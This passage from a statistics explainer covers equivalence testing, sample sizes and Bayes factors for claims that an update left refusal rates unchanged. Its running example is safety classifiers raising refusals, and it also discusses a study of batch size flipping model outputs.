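| 20,000 | over 99% | 84% | 5% |

Larger samples help developers whose claims are true, and the chance of a false claim stays at or below 5%.

If the classifiers have no effect at all, the number of conversations needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p)/m² ≈ 8,100.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 comes from allowing a 10% chance of failure on each side, since the observed difference could be too high or too low by chance. A non-inferiority test can fail on only one side, so 0.842 replaces 1.282 and about 5,900 conversations are enough.

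Sample sizes grow quickly if there is a small true effect. With a true rise of 0.2 pp, the study has to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5, so the gap that matters is m − δ, or 0.3 pp:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(m − δ)² ≈ 17,600.

The right figure is 0.842 because nearly all the failures now happen on the upper side. If the true rise equaled the observed 0.38 pp, each group would need about 118,000 conversations. A developer who expects an intervention to have some effect should use that effect, rather than zero, to calculate the sample size.

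Pairing greatly reduces these sample sizes because the share of changed outcomes, p_d, replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula that assumes no true change. For example, if 5,000 conversations produce 30 new refusals and 11 lost ones, p_d is 41/5,000, or 0.82%. At that rate, a test with a 0.5 pp margin would need about 2,800 conversations, each run twice, instead of 8,100 in each group.

Singh built his sample-size tables this way, using the disagreement between compressed and original models in 1,707 published comparisons. In one of his own experiments, two compressed versions of the same model had accuracies 0.58 pp apart on 1,000 maths questions, but only the first version was right on 9.1% of the questions and only the second on 8.5%. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 pp would take 2,730 questions. His formula uses 0.842 where Lakens's version, which splits the risk of failure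 between the two sides, would use 1.282. His sample sizes therefore give about a 60% chance of passing when there is no true change, not the 80% he intended. For 80%, this comparison would need about 3,800 questions, which strengthens his complaint about small evaluations.

### When both tests are run on the same data

A difference test checks whether the interval excludes zero, and an equivalence test checks whether it stays inside the margin. The two results can combine in four ways. The 19 extra refusals can lead to any of the four, depending on the margin and on whether Anthropic compared separate samples or ran the classifiers on one set of answers.

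| Design | Margin | p-value, difference | p-value, equivalence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 1 pp | 0.10 | 0.004 | No change detected, and any change is within the margin |
| Separate samples | 0.5 pp | 0.10 | 0.30 | Undetermined |
| Paired | 1 pp | 0.000004 | below 0.001 | Refusals rose, but by less than the margin |
| Paired | 0.5 pp | 0.000004 | 0.13 | Refusals rose, perhaps by more than the margin |

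The first two rows would both appear in a system card as "no significant difference", but only the first supports a claim of no relevant change. A reader who sees only the difference test cannot tell them apart.

In the third row, the analyst has shown both that refusals changed and that the change was too small to matter. These findings are consistent, and together they are more useful than either alone. This result becomes common in very large samples. A developer who gets it should report that refusals rose slightly and give the interval.

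Even with pairing, the data don't show that the difference lies within 0.5 pp. The exact 90% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.56 pp, which is much narrower than the interval without pairing but still extends beyond the margin.

### Claims about many categories of harm

System cards often divide results into categories such as child safety, illegal drugs and self-harm, and a developer may want to claim that an update made no category worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a way to test this claim. The developer sets a tolerance for each category, runs a non-inferiority test on each one, and releases the new model only if it passes every test. Otherwise the old model stays in use.

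Analysts who run many tests usually make each one stricter, for example by dividing 5% by the number of tests, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. A developer who will claim success only if every category passes doesn't need this correction. Suppose an update makes self-harm responses worse by more than the tolerance, but every other category is fine. The developer will make a false claim only if the self-harm test passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other categories there are. For the same reason, TOST doesn't double the risk of error by using two tests.

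Requiring every category to pass lowers the power of the overall test. With 8,100 conversations per group in each category and no true changes, each category has an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 pp. If there are ten categories with independent results, the chance that all ten pass is only 11%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 14,700 conversations per group in every category.

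Checking only that no category got significantly worse can let through a model that exceeds the tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated this "no detected harm" rule and the non-inferiority rule for a model with 32 categories and 512 test examples in each. The model dropped 2.2 points in one category, where the limit was 2. It passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. With a single category, it had passed the "no detected harm" rule in 92.7% of trials. Adding categories raised that rate because the usual correction for many tests makes each harm harder to detect.

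The 99.7% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a drop of 2.2 points instead of 2 matters little. But the same paper includes a calculation with a serious regression. If the true drop is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10, the "no detected harm" rule leads to the model's release about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

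Corrections for multiple tests are necessary when a developer can choose among the results. In another of the simulations, a developer tested 100 versions of a model, all slightly beyond the tolerance, and was willing to release any version that passed. This led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials without a correction, and in 3.0% when the 5% significance level was divided by 100. A correction is also necessary for a claim about which categories passed, rather than a claim that they all did. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, 17% of the comparisons passed an equivalence test before correction and 8% passed afterwards.

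### An audit with margins set in advance

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an example of an equivalence test with a margin fixed beforehand. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, but companies that sell access to models often reveal only the probabilities of the top few tokens, perhaps 20 out of 200,000. Researchers use these probabilities to calculate calibration error, the typical gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The paper tested whether hiding the rest of the list changes the calculated error on multiple-choice questions.

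The first part of the audit is a mathematical argument that, if a question has four possible answers, hiding other tokens can affect the result only to the extent that the list omits some of those four answers' probability. The second part is an equivalence test with a pre-registered margin of 0.02 in calibration error. The researchers used a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. Each drawn question includes both its full and its shortened list, so variation between questions mostly cancels out. The test passes if the middle 90% of the resampled differences lies inside the margin.

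The equivalence test passed in all four conditions, and the largest difference was 0.00006, more than 300 times smaller than the margin of 0.02. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, with four models, 13 list lengths and p-values below 0.001. Sneiderman writes that the tests "actually prove the effect is zero", which is too strong, because an equivalence test with this margin shows only that the effect is smaller than 0.02. The mathematical argument and the tiny observed differences are better reasons to think the effect is close to zero.

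The result also applies only to multiple-choice questions. Sneiderman found that when models wrote freely, a list of 20 tokens left out more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five.

In the same audit, the researchers compared three other pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, with a margin of 0.015 on a different accuracy score for probabilities. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, which changed how randomly the model chose its words, the interval excluded zero but did not fit inside the margin, as with the paired refusals at 0.5 pp. The researchers reported this as a limit of their sample. Without a margin, they could easily have described the other two comparisons as showing no difference.

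### Small samples and late margins

Small studies can hardly ever pass equivalence tests, which is the most practical objection to them. With a baseline of 1.2% and a margin of 0.5 pp, a developer with fewer than about 2,600 conversations in each group will fail even if the two observed refusal rates are exactly equal, because the 90% interval extends past the margin on both sides. Zhang, Wu and Qian had this problem when they tested their procedure on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and allowed a drop of 3 points. Every proposed update failed, including some that were slightly more accurate on average than the old model. A company that followed such a rule with too little data would keep rejecting good updates.

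Advocates reply that an inconclusive test reflects a real lack of evidence. If 1,000 conversations can't distinguish no change from a rise of 0.5 percentage points, a developer shouldn't claim to have distinguished them. The developer can collect more data, pair the prompts, or say that the result is undetermined. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) takes the last option. It compared success rates on 40 tasks, using a margin of 10 percentage points, and found differences of −10.00 and −9.58 points. The p-values were about 0.5 because the observed differences were close to the margin, and the paper reports that neither comparison met the criterion.

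This reply is convincing about the evidence, but a company still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Keeping the old system is sensible if that system is safe, but if the update fixes a dangerous flaw, waiting for 8,100 conversations to rule out a small rise in refusals could be worse than releasing the update.

Margins also add up. Five updates could each pass with a 0.5 pp margin and together raise refusals by almost 2.5 pp. Besides comparison with a fixed reference model, Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest setting a total budget for the whole series.

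Critics object most often to margins chosen after the results are known. A developer who sees that the 90% interval ends at 0.77 pp can announce a margin of 0.8 pp and pass. A small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text to their internal components. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten at 0.03.

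The simplest solution is to register the margin before collecting data. Developers don't always think of this in time, and *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) asks whether they can still choose a margin afterward. It also points out that defining a margin is among the hardest parts of the method. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) goes further and asks whether researchers should treat equivalence as a testing problem at all. The 5% limit on false claims applies only to the margin the researcher stated, so the guarantee may mean little if nobody can defend that margin.

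Some researchers report results for several margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared 28 pairs of models, set its main margin at 5 percentage points and added results for 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) took a similar approach on a 100-point scale of translation quality. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the margin, although the researchers still choose which margins to show.

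*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one the data support. For the classifier example, that is 0.38 + 1.645 × 0.234, or about 0.77 pp. This bound is the end of the 90% interval further from zero, so researchers can't manipulate it by picking a convenient margin. Over many studies, the true change would exceed the reported bound at most 5% of the time.

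But every study, even a very poor one, passes some margin, so reporting such a bound is not the same as claiming no relevant change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore calls its figures "exclusion bounds" and treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is larger than any margin a reasonable person would defend. If Anthropic had written that the classifiers raised refusals by less than 0.77 pp, a reader who could accept a rise of 1 pp would have been satisfied, and one who could accept only 0.5 pp would have known to ask for more data.

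## Bayes factors for an effect of exactly zero

Neither a difference test nor an equivalence test can favour an effect of exactly zero over a tiny one. Some statisticians think both methods therefore fail to provide what researchers often want most, positive support for the null hypothesis, so they use a Bayes factor instead. In the classifier example, the Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the classifiers had no effect at all on refusals with how probable they are if the classifiers had some effect.

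### Why a test should be able to support the null

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, developed the method in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) explains that Jeffreys wanted to compare the predictions of two scientific theories, and that the comparison could favor either one. The null hypothesis was one of the two theories.

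In one of Kass and Raftery's examples, biologists studying a strain of *E. coli* thought that a certain mutation arose during faulty DNA repair. If they were right, the mutation would be equally common in two lines of cells. They found nearly equal proportions and no significant difference, but they couldn't tell from this how strongly the data favoured their theory.

Jeffreys's tests were unpopular for decades, partly because his writing is hard to follow and partly because common statistical software didn't include them. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues revived his test for comparing two averages. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have since built free software for this and many similar tests. These psychologists argue that important theories often include claims that something stays the same, such as the invariance laws of physics.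 Researchers can't gather evidence for such claims with a method that can only reject them.

This argument also applies to software. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a programmer who rewrites code that should leave a website's appearance unchanged, and who wants to confirm that the rewrite had no unintended consequences. Exactly zero is a realistic hypothesis in that case. A Bayes factor can also distinguish data that support the null from data that are too weak to support either hypothesis, which give a value near 1.

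### Averaging over the possible effects

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two probabilities:

BF01 = P(data | H₀) / P(data | H₁).

H₀ is the point null, δ = 0, and H₁ is the hypothesis that δ has some other value. A BF01 of 4 means the data are four times as probable under H₀ as under H₁, and a BF01 of 0.25 means the reverse.

The top of the ratio is just the likelihood at δ = 0. The bottom is harder to calculate because H₁ covers many possible effects, and the data have a different probability under each. The analyst has to state a prior π(δ), which gives the probability of each effect size if there is an effect, and use it to average the likelihood:

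P(data | H₁) = ∫ L(δ) π(δ) dδ.

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood.

In the classifier example, the data are 3.7 times as probable under a true rise of 0.38 pp as under no change. If H₁ consisted only of that rise, BF01 would be 1/3.7, or 0.27. If H₁ instead gave equal probability to ten effects, one of 0.38 pp and nine so large that the data practically rule them out, the average likelihood under H₁ would be only a tenth as high, and BF01 would be 2.7. The same data would then favour the null, even though the best-fitting effect is still 0.38 pp, because H₁ put 90% of its probability on the nine large effects.

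### From prior odds to posterior odds

A Bayes factor is not the probability that the null is true. To get that probability, a reader also needs to know how plausible the null was beforehand:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Suppose an analyst reports a BF01 of 5.7. A reader who had given an effect of exactly zero a probability of 50% would now give it 85%, and one who had given it 10% would now give it 39%. Many Bayesians like this approach because the analyst can report one number and readers can combine it with their own opinions. But it works only if readers also accept the analyst's prior for the size of the effect, because the Bayes factor depends on that prior.

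Gronau and colleagues' software gives "no effect" a prior probability of 50% unless the user changes it. This is reasonable for testing the programmer's rewrite of the website code, but high for testing a classifier that a company built to block conversations.

Kass and Raftery also interpret the Bayes factor in a way that doesn't require either hypothesis to be true. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the first observation, then for the second given the first, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the hypothesis's marginal likelihood, so the Bayes factor compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. A point null that is slightly false can still predict better than a vague alternative.

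### The normal approximation

The calculation is simple if the observed difference d is normally distributed with standard error s, and the true effect under H₁ has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation t. A large t gives substantial probability to large effects in both directions.

If there is no effect, d varies around zero only because of sampling luck, so its variance is s². If there is an effect, the effect itself also varies, and the variances add up to s² + t². The marginal likelihoods are therefore the heights of two bell curves at d, both centred on zero:

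- under H₀, exp[−d²/(2s²)] / √(2πs²)
- under H₁, exp[−d²/(2(s² + t²))] / √(2π(s² + t²)).

Dividing the first expression by the second, and writing z for d/s, gives

BF01 = √(1 + t²/s²) × exp[ −(z²/2) × t²/(t² + s²) ].

The square root lowers the support for H₁ when H₁ allows a wide range of effects. If t is much larger than s, the bell curve for H₁ is wide and low, so H₁ gives little probability to any particular result. This term is never below 1, so it always favours the null. It also grows as the standard error shrinks, which is why, as *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) notes, the Bayes factor and the p-value can lead to different conclusions in very large samples.

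The exponential is 1 when the observed difference is zero and falls quickly as z grows, which reduces the support for H₀. The fraction t²/(t² + s²) makes this reduction smaller when t is small, because H₁ then consists mostly of effects near zero and hardly fits the data better than H₀ does.

For the classifier example, s is 0.234 pp and z is 1.62. With a prior standard deviation of 5 pp,

BF01 = 21.38 × 0.2687 ≈ 5.7,

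so the data favour no effect. With 0.5 pp,

BF01 = 2.36 × 0.339 ≈ 0.8,

so they very slightly favour an effect. The exponential differs little between the two calculations. Most of the change comes from the square root, which depends on the prior and the standard error but not on the observed difference.

### Two Bayesian tests for comparing rates

Analysts who compare two proportions usually work directly with the counts. They choose between two standard tests, which differ in their priors.

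Gunel and Dickey developed a Bayes factor for tables of counts in 1974, and Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables*, described versions for several ways of collecting such data. When the analyst fixes the size of each group, the two rates are independent under H₁, and each has a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The default is uniform, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Under H₀, both groups share a single rate, which also has a uniform distribution. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* used this independent-rates test, which is the default for comparing proportions in JASP, a free statistics program.

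Kass and Vaidyanathan published the other test in 1992, and Gronau and colleagues built their software on it. It measures the effect as the log odds ratio, ψ, which is the logarithm of the odds of refusal with the classifiers minus the logarithm of the odds without them. The odds are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of no refusal. Under H₁, ψ has a normal prior, by default with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the two log odds also has a normal prior, but the choice of that prior usually has little influence on the result.

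For 60 and 79 refusals, the independent-rates test gives a BF01 of about 46. The log-odds test gives about 1.7.

To see where 46 comes from, suppose someone knows that Claude refuses 1.2% of conversations without the classifiers. The independent uniform priors still give a 50% chance that it refuses more than half of conversations with the classifiers, and a 98.8% chance that refusals rose. J. V. Howard made this objection in 1998 with an example about infected cattle, which Gronau and colleagues quote. If 80% of English cows have a virus, independent uniform priors give an 80% chance that the rate among Scottish cows is lower. Most people would expect the Scottish rate to be close to 80% too, with no strong view about which was higher.

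Counting the conversations one at a time shows how quickly the Bayes factor comes to favor the null, H₀. Suppose the analyst has already counted the 5,000 conversations without classifiers. For the first conversation with classifiers, the probability of a refusal is 1.2% under H₀ and 50% under H₁. If that conversation doesn't end in a refusal, the probability under H₁ falls to 1/3, then to 1/4 after a second without a refusal, and it takes about 81 in a row to get down to 1.2%. By then BF01 is already about 30. Yet 81 conversations without a refusal would be unremarkable at a true rate of 1.2%, and not very surprising at twice that rate, so the Bayes factor favors H₀ only because H₁ started from absurd predictions.

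The log-odds prior has less of this problem, because the same change in log odds is a smaller change in percentage points when the baseline rate is near zero. An effect one standard deviation above zero multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7, which raises a baseline rate of 50% to 73% but a baseline rate of 1.2% to only 3.2%.

The two tests should therefore agree much better when rates are near 50%. Gronau and colleagues' paper includes a made-up dataset on whether a training course stops new employees from quitting. In it, 249 of 500 employees stayed without the training and 269 of 500 stayed after receiving it. The independent-rates test gives a BF01 of about 5.7 and the log-odds test gives about 3.6. These differ by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 27 for the refusals.

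*A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander et al., 2021) applied both tests to 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The median BF01 was 12.30 with the independent-rates test and 4.79 with the log-odds test. The two tests' results differed most for studies with very low or very high rates. Medical trials often measure rare outcomes such as deaths, and refusals of ordinary requests are also rare.

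The two tests can even favour opposite conclusions. If the classifiers had produced 90 refusals instead of 79, the p-value would be about 0.01. The independent-rates test would still favour no effect by nearly 8 to 1, while the log-odds test would favour an effect by about 3 to 1. Dablander and colleagues found a similar reversal in data on aspirin. They recommend the log-odds test as the new default, and *Bayesian Tests of Two Proportions*, a tutorial for R and JASP users, also emphasises the advantage of a prior that links the two rates. The log-odds test is clearly the better choice for refusal rates near 1%, because a developer who reports a Bayes factor from the independent-rates test makes "no effect" look good by comparing it with an alternative nobody believed.

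Both tests assume separate samples. If the data are paired and all 19 changes are added refusals, the probability of this result under the null is (1/2)¹⁹, as in McNemar's test. Under an H₁ with a uniform prior on the chance that a change is an added refusal, the probability is 1/20. BF01 is then about 0.00004, or 26,000 to 1 in favour of an effect. A developer who ignored the pairing could report a Bayes factor of 46 in favour of no effect, even though the paired data are strong evidence of one.

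### How much the answer depends on the prior

Critics object that an analyst can get almost any amount of support for the null by choosing the prior. The running example supports this objection. Every row of this table uses the same 60 and 79 refusals.

| Prior under H₁ | BF01 | Probability of no effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 pp | 0.72 | 42% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 pp | 0.80 | 44% |
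| Normal, standard deviation 1 pp | 1.3 | 56% |
| Normal on the log odds ratio, standard deviation 1 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 pp | 5.7 | 85% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 pp | 11 | 92% |
| Independent uniform rates | 46 | 98% |

Using a wide normal prior means assuming that large effects are likely, even though it may look like an admission of ignorance. With a standard deviation of 10 pp, the prior gives a probability of about 92% to changes of more than 1 pp in either direction. The data rule out nearly all of those changes, so the Bayes factor favors the null, and BF01 grows without limit as the prior widens.

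An analyst can't use the prior to push the result nearly as far towards an effect. Among normal priors centred on zero, the one least favourable to the null has a standard deviation of 0.3 pp and gives a BF01 of 0.72, so with any such prior these counts favour an effect by at most 1.4 to 1. The choice of prior can therefore help a developer who wants to announce that refusals didn't change much more than it can help a critic who wants to show that they did.

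The most convincing reply from defenders of Bayes factors is that analysts should use an informed prior, based on what people know about effects of this kind. Gronau and colleagues cite research finding that website changes often alter the share of visitors who buy something by less than 0.5%. Their software lets an expert state a few quantiles, such as a median change and a value that the change will exceed only 5% of the time, and then finds the normal prior that fits them best.

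An informed prior can also specify a direction. Anthropic's classifiers were much more likely to raise refusals than to lower them. If H₁ allows only rises, using the upper half of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, BF01 falls from 0.80 to 0.43. The data are then 2.3 times as probable under a rise as under no change, which is still weak evidence.

The right width for the prior isn't obvious even to someone who knows the project. A prior that allowed for large rises in the refusal rate might have been sensible for the early classifiers, which refused about 44% of traffic. For the improved version, a prior that assumed a typical effect of 5 percentage points was much harder to defend. Even rough knowledge rules out the priors that favour the null most strongly, though where to get the evidence for an informed prior is a separate problem.

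Another reply is to show readers how the result depends on the prior, a check that Kass and Raftery consider both important and feasible. A sensitivity plot shows the Bayes factor against the width of the prior. In the running example, BF01 rises above 1 when the prior standard deviation is about 0.74 pp, above 3 at about 2.6 pp and above 10 at about 8.7 pp. A reader who doubts that a tuned classifier would typically change the refusal rate by 8.7 pp can see that these data don't support the null by 10 to 1.

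But a sensitivity check is limited by the range of priors it covers, and Dablander and colleagues warn against relying on it too much. Suppose an analyst starts with the independent-rates test and replaces the uniform distributions with other symmetric beta distributions. BF01 is about 17 when both parameters of each distribution are 0.5, and about 550 when both are 2. The result favours the null by a wide margin every time, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because all these priors treat the two rates as unrelated. The log-odds test, which links the rates, gives a BF01 of 1.7.

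Some analysts avoid the choice by using a stated default. This prevents them from adjusting the prior after seeing the data and lets readers compare studies. Gronau and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 1 for the log odds ratio because it covers a wide range of reasonable effects without favouring the null too much. They also warn that large changes to this number can greatly change the result. The two standard tests show that different conventional defaults can lead to opposite conclusions.

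Kass and Raftery discuss an approximation, the Schwarz criterion, that doesn't seem to need a prior at all. When the null fixes a single parameter, it gives

BF01 ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2),

where n is the total number of observations. With 10,000 conversations, BF01 is about 27. But the criterion corresponds to a prior that carries as much information as one observation, and in the classifier example this means a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 23 pp. The analyst has still used a prior, and a very wide one. Kass and Raftery see the criterion as a reference procedure for cases where priors are hard to set, and it is useful for that. It is a bad choice for refusals of everyday traffic, where nobody expects a change of 23 pp.

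None of these replies makes the result independent of the prior, but together they can narrow the range of reasonable answers, and they narrow it a lot in the running example. Anyone who thinks the finished classifiers would probably change refusals by about 1 pp or less will get a Bayes factor close to 1 from a normal prior centred on zero. The data then provide almost no evidence about whether the effect is exactly zero, so Anthropic couldn't have used them to support a literal claim of no effect.

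### What "strong evidence" is worth

Researchers often translate a Bayes factor into words. Jeffreys suggested a scale for doing this, and Kass and Raftery raised the thresholds for strong evidence. Lee and Wagenmakers relabelled the categories in 2014 (Statlect, *Jeffreys scale*). Kass and Raftery also condensed Jeffreys's scale into four categories, and the table below uses that version.

| Result | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers |
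|---|---|---|---|
| BF01 = 46 | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
| BF01 = 5.7 | Substantial | Positive | Moderate |
| BF01 = 1.7 | Not worth more than a bare mention | Not worth more than a bare mention | Anecdotal |

The scales mostly agree about which results are weak but disagree more about those in the middle. The median Bayes factor of 12.30 from the medical trials is "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale and on Lee and Wagenmakers's, but only "positive" evidence on Kass and Raftery's, where "strong" starts at 20.

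These labels can help readers who have no feel for the numbers, and they discourage people from overinterpreting a Bayes factor of 2. But Kass and Raftery call the categories a rough description of scientific standards of evidence and accept that the standard may depend on context. Any Bayes factor above 100 is decisive on Jeffreys's scale, yet they cite the forensic statistician Ian Evett, who argued that forensic evidence alone should decide a criminal trial only if the odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1.

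A label such as "strong evidence" also hides both the prior on the rates and the prior probability of no effect. The label might come from a Bayes factor of 46 that depends on independent uniform priors for the rates. If a reader gave a classifier only a 1% chance of having exactly no effect, a Bayes factor of 46 would raise that to just 32%. A developer claiming strong evidence that refusals did not change should publish the Bayes factor, the prior behind it and the raw counts, so that a reader who finds the prior unreasonable can redo the calculation.

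## Replacing exact zero with a small effect

The Bayes factors for the classifier example all measured support for an effect of exactly zero. Many statisticians and psychologists think this is the wrong hypothesis to test, because almost every real change has some effect, however small. If they are right, a developer should test whether refusals changed by less than some margin. Equivalence tests do this, and so do two Bayesian methods.

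### Whether an effect is ever exactly zero

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Paul Meehl reported that he and a colleague had checked 45 miscellaneous variables against one another, including birth order, religion and liking for school, in data on 55,000 Minnesota high school students. They found a statistically significant association in 91% of the pairs. Meehl concluded that a psychologist who predicts only "some difference" will nearly always be proved right if the sample is large enough. Jacob Cohen made a similar complaint in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994), where he called the hypothesis of exactly no effect the "nil hypothesis" to distinguish it from other null hypotheses that researchers could test but usually don't.

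Meehl's students had not been assigned their religion or birth order at random, so his figures are weaker evidence about controlled experiments. But if a classifier can only add refusals, one false alarm in ten million conversations is enough to make δ positive. Retraining a model can both add and remove refusals, but these changes would have to cancel out exactly to leave the refusal rate unchanged.

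Experiments can also create small differences. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) gives the example of a test for extrasensory perception. Most scientists would readily believe that a subject has none, but minor biases in the experiment will usually keep the expected result from being exactly zero. A developer who changes how the company stores its logs could have the same problem. The change may not affect any answers, but refusal rates could still differ slightly from one week to the next because users asked about different things.

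### Batching and refusals

An effect of exactly zero is most plausible for changes that in theory leave a model's calculations the same. One such change is batching, in which a company processes several users' requests together to use its chips more efficiently. If the model always picks the most probable next token, a request should get the same answer whether it runs alone or in a batch of 32.

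Batch size can sometimes change a model's answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last few digits, and the batch size can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching can change a refusal into compliance.

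One of Kadadekar's experiments, with 14,250 records, varied which other requests shared a batch with the test prompt. He found no aggregate effect and reported that the smallest effect he could have detected was 4.7 percentage points. But he also found 31 cases in which the outcome flipped between safe and unsafe, and 28 of them became unsafe.

These results are hard to reconcile. If flips do favour the unsafe direction, they don't cancel out, so there is an aggregate effect, though it may be far smaller than 4.7 pp. If the flips were independent, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.000005 for a split of 28 to 3. Kadadekar says, however, that this test found nothing, perhaps because he applied it to smaller groups or corrected for many comparisons. The flips also come from three conditions, and the evidence is weaker if the same prompts flipped in more than one of them. The strongest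 single condition had a p-value of 0.006.

The tendency to flip toward unsafe answers may not be general either. In a larger experiment on batch size with 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. Some models had no flips, while the least stable one changed its answer on 2.39% of safety prompts.

In the most informative experiment, Kadadekar tested the explanation directly by rerunning 55 prompts whose scores had changed in earlier runs. With ordinary serving software, the label flipped for 22 of them. He then switched to a batch-invariant kernel, a low-level program that does the arithmetic in the same way whatever the batch size. No labels flipped, and the wording of every answer stayed the same. By itself, 0 out of 55 is compatible with a flip rate of up to about 5%. Exactly zero is believable here because the kernel removes the only known cause of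 the flips and the text came out identical.

This is a single-author workshop paper, and most of its evidence comes from small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring overcounted flips. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidates by hand and judged only 17 to be real, and no second reviewer checked his judgements. He estimates that the true rate in that experiment was about 0.16%. Still, 17 real flips show that the effect of batching on individual answers is not exactly zero. Batching seemed a much safer case for a point null than any classifier, yet the point null became plausible only with a specially designed kernel.

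### When a point null can stand in for a small interval

Defenders of the point null mostly accept that effects are rarely zero. Berger and Sellke (1987) agree but argue that a point null can realistically approximate a hypothesis about a small interval. Berger and Delampady's example is the claim that vitamin C has no effect on the common cold. It surely has some effect, perhaps a tiny one, but a scientist who makes this claim means that the effect is negligible.

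A Bayesian who believes the claim has a prior with a narrow spike around zero. Specifying the spike's width and shape is difficult because people aren't good at distinguishing between tiny effects. Berger and Delampady therefore replace the spike with a single point at zero that has the same total probability. This does little harm if the data are about equally probable under every effect in the spike, because the spike and the point then predict the data about equally well.

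They worked out how narrow the interval has to be. As a rule of thumb, its full width should be no more than half a standard error, which means that

2m ≤ SE/2, or m ≤ SE/4.

Berger and Delampady call this quantity the sample standard deviation, but their formula for it, σ/√n, is the standard error. The exact limit depends on the result. They would allow a margin of up to about 0.6 standard errors for a p-value of 0.10, which is close to the one in the classifier example, and up to about 0.25 standard errors for a p-value of 0.001. Similarly, treating the interval as a point changes the p-value by at most 10% if the margin is below roughly a sixth to a quarter of a standard error.

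In the classifier example, the standard error is 0.234 pp, so the rule of thumb allows a margin of about 0.06 pp, or three refusals in 5,000 conversations. A margin of 0.5 pp is more than eight times too wide. The point null would approximate that margin only if the study had no more than about 60 conversations in each group, and the expected number of refusals per group would then be less than one. The approximation is a good answer to critics who say that point nulls are always unreasonable, but it doesn't help a developer who would tolerate a rise of 0.5 pp and has enough data to learn anything about a rise of that size.

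Casella and Roger Berger (1987) had a different objection. They thought the precise hypotheses that James Berger and Delampady had in mind were uncommon. In their view, important tests usually concern whether an effect is above or below some value, and nobody strongly believes that it is close to that value. Berger and Delampady reply that such questions are usually better treated as decisions than as tests. For over-refusal, Casella and Berger's description seems more accurate. A developer wants to know whether a classifier adds too many refusals, and has no reason to believe that the number added is close to zero.

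### Bayes factors for an interval

The obvious alternative is to test the interval itself, as equivalence tests do. But according to *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019), a frequentist test can only measure evidence against its default hypothesis, which here is a relevant change. Many Bayesians want to treat the two hypotheses more equally.

Morey and Rouder (2011), in *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, showed how to do this with Bayes factors. One hypothesis is that δ lies between −m and m, and the other is that it lies outside. The analyst states a single prior for δ, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the data come in, and then updates it. The interval Bayes factor is the change in the odds:

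BF = [P(inside | data) / P(outside | data)] ÷ [P(inside) / P(outside)].

With a margin of 0.5 pp and a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, the prior probability that δ is inside the margin is 68.3%, because that share of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre. The prior odds are 0.683/0.317, or about 2.15.

The data then pull the distribution towards the observed difference. With a normal prior of standard deviation t and a standard error s, the updated distribution is also normal, with

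mean = d × t²/(t² + s²) = 0.38 × 0.82 ≈ 0.31 pp

standard deviation = s × √[t²/(t² + s²)] = 0.234 × 0.91 ≈ 0.21 pp.

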